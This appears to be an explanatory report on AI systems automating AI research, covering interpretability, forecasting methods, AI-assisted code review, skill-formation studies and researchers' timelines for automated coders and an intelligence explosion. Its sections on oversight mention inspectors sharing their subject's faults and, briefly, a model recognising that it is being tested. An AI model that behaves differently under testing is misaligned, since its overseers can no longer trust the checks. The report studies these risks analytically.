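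The method isn't limited to Claude, since Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an openly available model. But the J-space emerged in Transformers during training, without anyone designing it, so a model with a very different architecture might have an equally readable part or none at all. Researchers would have to look for such a part again each time the architecture changed.

### Forecasts, proofs and help from other AI

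Some properties of a model remain predictable even if nobody can explain the model. When developers train a series of models with the same method and more and more computing power, *C*, their average error at predicting text usually follows a scaling law:

error = *E* + *k*/*C*^α

Here *E* is the error that would remain even with unlimited computing power, and developers estimate *k* and α from small models. Suppose three small models use 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power and have errors of 1, 0.8 and 0.64 above *E*. Each tenfold increase in computing power cuts this excess error by a fifth, so a model with 100,000 units should have an excess of about 0.33. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final error this way, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

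This works equally well whether a person or a machine chose the architecture, as long as somebody trains the small models first. But it forecasts average error, and two models with the same average error can differ in whether they write secure code or deceive their users. If machines changed the architecture every few weeks, developers would also have to fit a new curve each time, and they would have less experience of whether it holds for large models.

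A proof can give stronger guarantees. Engineers have proved that certain small programs, including seL4, the core of an operating system, do exactly what a mathematical specification requires. People could require a machine to supply such a proof with each design, as the Gödel machine would for each change to its own code. They wouldn't need to trust the machine or follow the proof themselves, because a short, well-tested program can check every step.

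Formal proof would suit much of AI development. A company could demand proof that a faster version of its training code gives the same results as the old one. But writing the specification for a whole model is difficult because nobody has a mathematical definition of "behaves as its makers intend", and a proof that a model meets the wrong definition would be useless.

People can also use AI to inspect AI. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer based on Claude now reads every proposed change to the company's code before it can be merged. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. That is valuable, since expert engineers had missed all of these bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed the other two-thirds.

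The larger worry is that the inspector may share the faults of the system it inspects, particularly if both are versions of the same model. A company could use different models to check one another, or test the inspector by planting known faults. Gurnee and colleagues did something similar when they tried the lens on models they knew had been trained to misbehave. Such a test only measures how well an inspector finds the kinds of fault people think to plant.

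### Reviewing code that people didn't write

People already struggle to check machine work in ordinary programming. Anthropic expects its staff to review code rather than write it once Claude's code is as good as theirs. One employee hadn't written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

Anthropic's human reviewers have become a bottleneck. Suppose engineers used to spend one day a week reviewing their colleagues' code. Anthropic now merges eight times as much code per person, so reviewing it with the same care would take eight days a week. The company can review less carefully, leave more of the reviewing to AI, or merge less code. The software company that He and colleagues studied left more of the reviewing to AI.

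People also need enough skill to notice what is wrong, and using AI may keep them from acquiring it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial, which Shen worked on as part of a fellowship at Anthropic. The trial recruited 52 people who regularly used the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks with Trio, and half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write a complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

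The people who had used AI scored lower by 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Anthropic gives the averages as 50% and 67% in the text of its summary, but its chart shows about 50% and 65%, which fits the 4.15 points better. The difference was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer most needs. People with the assistant took about 23 minutes on average and those without it about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

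Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and found that the effect depended on how people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
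| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn. The pattern is still plausible, because people without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them, which is probably how they learned to find errors. The trial lasted about an hour and measured what people learned about one new library, so it can't show whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because people have even less need to think about the code, but they didn't test this.

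In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with the option of asking it for help, then without it again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last phase. They may have asked because they found the puzzles hard, which would make AI look more harmful than it is.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use went with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those who had been on teams for the ICPC or the equivalent competition for school pupils. AI companies recruit from this elite, so the companies' reviewers may be less affected than ordinary programmers. Evidence about AI's effect on skill remains thin. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), the records of how millions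 of people use AI don't include what they learned, while the experiments that measure learning have at most about a thousand participants.

### Which ability is most at risk

People's ability to explain AI systems has the least room to decline, because training already made these systems hard to explain when people designed them. Tools such as the Jacobian lens may improve that ability for a while. People can probably still forecast average performance from small models, but they will be less able to predict particular actions as systems become more capable, whoever designs them.

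If machines design AI systems, the ability people most need to keep is checking the machines' work, and it is also the ability most at risk. The amount to check grows with the machines' output while the number of skilled reviewers doesn't, and review is already a bottleneck even though people still design the models. Reviewers who delegate their own programming may also get less practice at finding errors. Checking becomes less reliable when nobody can explain a design well enough to know what to test, or when a model recognises that it is being tested.

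The more dramatic parts of the forecast remain conjecture. Nobody has shown that faults compound when models help to build their successors, or that a machine designing a whole AI system would produce one that people find harder to inspect. No machine has yet designed a frontier model, but researchers could start by studying smaller machine-designed models. The code is public for both ASI-Arch and DeltaNet, the human design that ASI-Arch was meant to improve. Using the same interpretability tools on both would show whether the machine's designs are any harder to understand.

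## What researchers and forecasters expect

No test can show when AI will surpass people at writing software or designing AI, so any predicted date depends on judgement. Researchers and forecasters have given their judgements in interviews, surveys and published predictions, many of which start from METR's time horizons or from AI companies' surveys of their own staff.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

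Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere. Seventeen described AI first helping people program, then working more independently and finally doing research, which is much the same order as in the two-step claim. One company researcher thought a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good" at machine learning research. But 15 distinguished carrying out research from coming up with ideas, which they often expected to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the hard part would be telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can easily produce plenty of both.

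Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, often because it would speed up all the others. It is less clear how many expected an intelligence explosion. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported that all but two said automated AI research could lead to one. Field and colleagues found only that all but two were comfortable discussing an explosion, or at least speculating about it, as a natural consequence of automation. The other two disliked the term. Sixteen of the interviews included technical reasons to doubt explosive growth.

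Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. All the company researchers said that their colleagues regularly discuss the subject. One academic said that raising it at a university can get you treated as "a bit of a crackpot".

Company staff may know more because they use models that the public hasn't seen, and METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rose when it included such models. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies have an incentive to impress investors. The interviews aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

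The 25 researchers aren't a representative sample either. Field and colleagues invited 182 people. They found some of them by searching for papers on "recursive self-improvement" and similar phrases, and they asked participants to recommend others. They also used Claude to classify some of the answers, including those about how serious the risk was.

### Putting probabilities on faster progress

In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute collected numerical forecasts from eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress, and from ten "superforecasters", who had very good records at predicting other events. The main question was whether AI would make as much progress in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

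The study measured progress in effective compute. If a new model is as good as an old one would have been with 100 times the computing power, effective compute has grown a hundredfold, whether the gain came from more chips or better algorithms. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year from 2018 to 2024 (an invented figure), it would have grown a millionfold in total. For the answer to be yes, it would then have to grow a millionfold in two years, or a thousandfold a year.

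The experts' median probability of a threefold acceleration in AI progress was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. When participants were asked to imagine that AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' rose only to 20.5%. Perhaps the experts already expected AI to get that far, or thought such projects were only part of what makes AI progress fast. They did consider a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers.

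The two groups disagreed far more about the effects on society. The experts' median probability was over 18% for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for each. The gap remained even when both groups assumed that AI progress had become ten times as fast. With so few participants, a few different answers could have changed these medians substantially, and on several questions individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

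METR later found that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled. This doesn't answer the main question, because the finding covers only one company, uses 2024 and 2025 as the baseline instead of 2018 to 2024, and shows less than a tripling.

### Dates for the automated coder

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed dates. It is known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. By January 2026 the team expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, a Romanian account of a Guardian story. The team's forecasts then moved earlier. The table shows the dates by which two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, thought each milestone was more likely than not to be reached. The figures come from the AI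 Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), and Lifland's posts.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Before METR's report | superhuman AI researcher | before 2029 | about 2030 |
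| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain their preferred method for dating the automated coder. It starts with the current coding uplift at AI companies, *u*. They assume that *u* − 1, the part of the speed-up that AI adds, doubles every *d* months. If the automated coder corresponds to an uplift of *U*, then

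months to go = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's best guesses were a current uplift of 2, a target of 20, and a doubling time of five months for the part of the uplift above 1. That part would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the uplift would reach the target in about May 2028. With a doubling time of three and a half months, the date would be November 2027. If the current uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the date would be spring 2030.

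The doubling time is hard to estimate. Anthropic's staff surveys suggest that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean a doubling time of two months. But the first figure is a median for people chosen because they used Claude Code heavily, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. Kokotajlo allowed for an unusually large jump in the later model's abilities and partly deferred to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

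Two other methods, which extrapolate time horizons and company revenue, gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this reassuring, but the agreement is weaker evidence because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their views. In April, Kokotajlo changed one input, the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone makes the date about six months earlier.

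Brendan Halstead, the third author of the August update, thought the model was too confident. He lowered the probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

### From coding to research

In these forecasts, AI surpasses humans at designing AI soon after it surpasses them at writing software. In 2026, before METR's report, Kokotajlo expected the automated coder around mid-2028 and the superhuman AI researcher by about the end of that year. Lifland expected both around 2030.

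Some early evidence suggests that research taste may not hold AI back for long. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks that test this taste, which led the forecasters to expect faster progress. But those tasks had checkable answers, unlike many of the choices researchers make.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a much longer gap. It forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at programming tasks that take a person years or even decades, if the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. Yet it put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from an earlier estimate of about 15%. The two forecasts can be reconciled because they define coding differently, and a narrower definition makes the gap before automated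 AI research longer. The automated coder has to take over all of a company's coding work, while the Redwood forecast for 2026 covers only the part that is easy to check.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI will be able to automate AI research projects that last months. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

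Their extrapolation from METR's time horizon depends heavily on the doubling time. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. If that doubled every three months, it would reach nearly four working years by mid-2028. If it doubled every 196 days, the average since 2019, it would reach only about six working weeks. An AI could reach such a horizon on METR's self-contained tasks without being able to run a research project.

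Chan and colleagues also estimate that after full automation, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half if research gets harder at the average estimated rate and there is no other bottleneck. The estimates of how fast research gets harder come from three areas of AI research. In two of them, the range of uncertainty includes values at which progress would slow down instead.

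In October 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI's internal goal was to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and added that the company might completely fail to meet it.

### After METR's report

Several forecasters moved their dates within days of METR's November report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues now all think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their estimate of a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, barring a deliberate slowdown. He also worries that some people now treat arrival in 2027 as expected rather than possible.

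According to Mother Jones, Ajeya Cotra of METR said some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Most people in the AI safety community still expect the most extreme risks to be a few years away.

We shouldn't count these forecasts as independent evidence, because the forecasters mostly know one another's work and were reacting to the same report. Anthropic had redacted that report's most important evidence. If the true acceleration is 1.3, at the low end of METR's range, rather than 2, the forecasters had much less reason to move their dates.

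### How earlier forecasts have done

The AI Futures Project compares its *AI 2027* scenario with events. In April 2026 it estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August it raised the figure to 70% to 90%. In November it calculated from METR's numbers that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. The August and November results aren't directly comparable, because the August figure combined several measures. AI's effect on the speed of AI research was the measure furthest behind in August. The November result covers only that measure, which is the hardest of them to estimate.

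The scenario correctly predicted that coding would become automated in early 2026. It wrongly predicted that China's government would combine the country's AI projects in the middle of the year, and it was also wrong about how prominent AI would become in the public's mind. These assessments come from the project's own evaluation, which has dropped some older predictions, so an outsider might score the scenario differently.

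Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI research to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If METR's much higher central estimate is right, his forecast was too low. METR's range starts at 1.3, however, so the two could still agree at that figure.

Some of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed also proposed milestones that we can now check. One company researcher thought METR's time horizon was about five doublings away from 40 hours and would double every four months. On that schedule, the horizon would have been about five hours in April 2026, but METR measured at least 16. A professor suggested watching for AI that writes 10,000 lines of correct code. The agents that ported Bun produced more than 50 times as many lines, although they kept a human design. A PhD student's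 harder test was for AI to propose a new approach to post-training and show that it works on a model with about 30 billion parameters. A-Evolve-Training worked with a model of that size but refined a recipe that people had written.

### What the sceptics expect

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called *AI 2027* a work of fiction. Malcolm Murray, an expert in managing AI risks, also expressed doubt in early 2026, saying that such a scenario would require AI to have many more of the practical skills needed in a complicated world. HotNews.ro quotes him as saying that "enormous inertia" will delay social change. He also said that over the previous year, many people had moved their forecast dates later after seeing how uneven AI's performance was. Kokotajlo's team was among them, but it has since moved its dates earlier three times.

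Naam accepts that AI's abilities are impressive and that the forecasters worked honestly with the data they had. He argues that forecasters should now rely on records of real work, in which AI completes much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply. Murray's point about inertia applies mainly to the wider economy. An AI company can change its research practices much faster than a hospital or a government can, so progress inside the companies could be rapid while most people saw little change.

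The PhD student who set the post-training test doubted that today's language models could produce ideas that change a whole field. Even experts with decades of experience can't reliably recognise such ideas in advance, so it is hard to train a model to prefer them. This objection applies only to designing AI, and it would still hold if AI wrote all of a company's code.

### Why the dates are hard to compare

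Small changes in the wording of a question can move forecasts by decades. In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates are hard to reconcile. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the corresponding date in a similar 2022 survey.

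The milestones in the forecasts differ just as much. OpenAI's automated researcher would work under human supervision, while the AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher would be good enough to replace a company's human researchers. OpenAI could therefore meet its March 2028 target without AI reaching the other milestone.

Most of the dates are also conditional. The 2023 survey assumed that science would continue without disruption. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some of its forecasters left that possibility out. All its forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible. If companies pause development or governments intervene, reaching these milestones late won't show that the forecasters misjudged the technology.

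Forecasters also have reasons to prefer particular answers. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that AI companies need to raise another $20 billion every year, and predicting that research will soon be automated helps to persuade investors. Academics may lose standing if they take an intelligence explosion seriously. The AI Futures Project doesn't sell AI, but it uses its forecast for 2027 to argue for an urgent pause or slowdown. These incentives don't make a forecast wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to forecasts with stated inputs that other people can change.

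METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried to avoid vague definitions by fixing the period, the size of the acceleration and the unit of measurement in advance. Someone would still have to judge when two very different models are equally capable, and no single benchmark can measure that. They therefore specified a hypothetical panel of experts who would compare the models' economic value.
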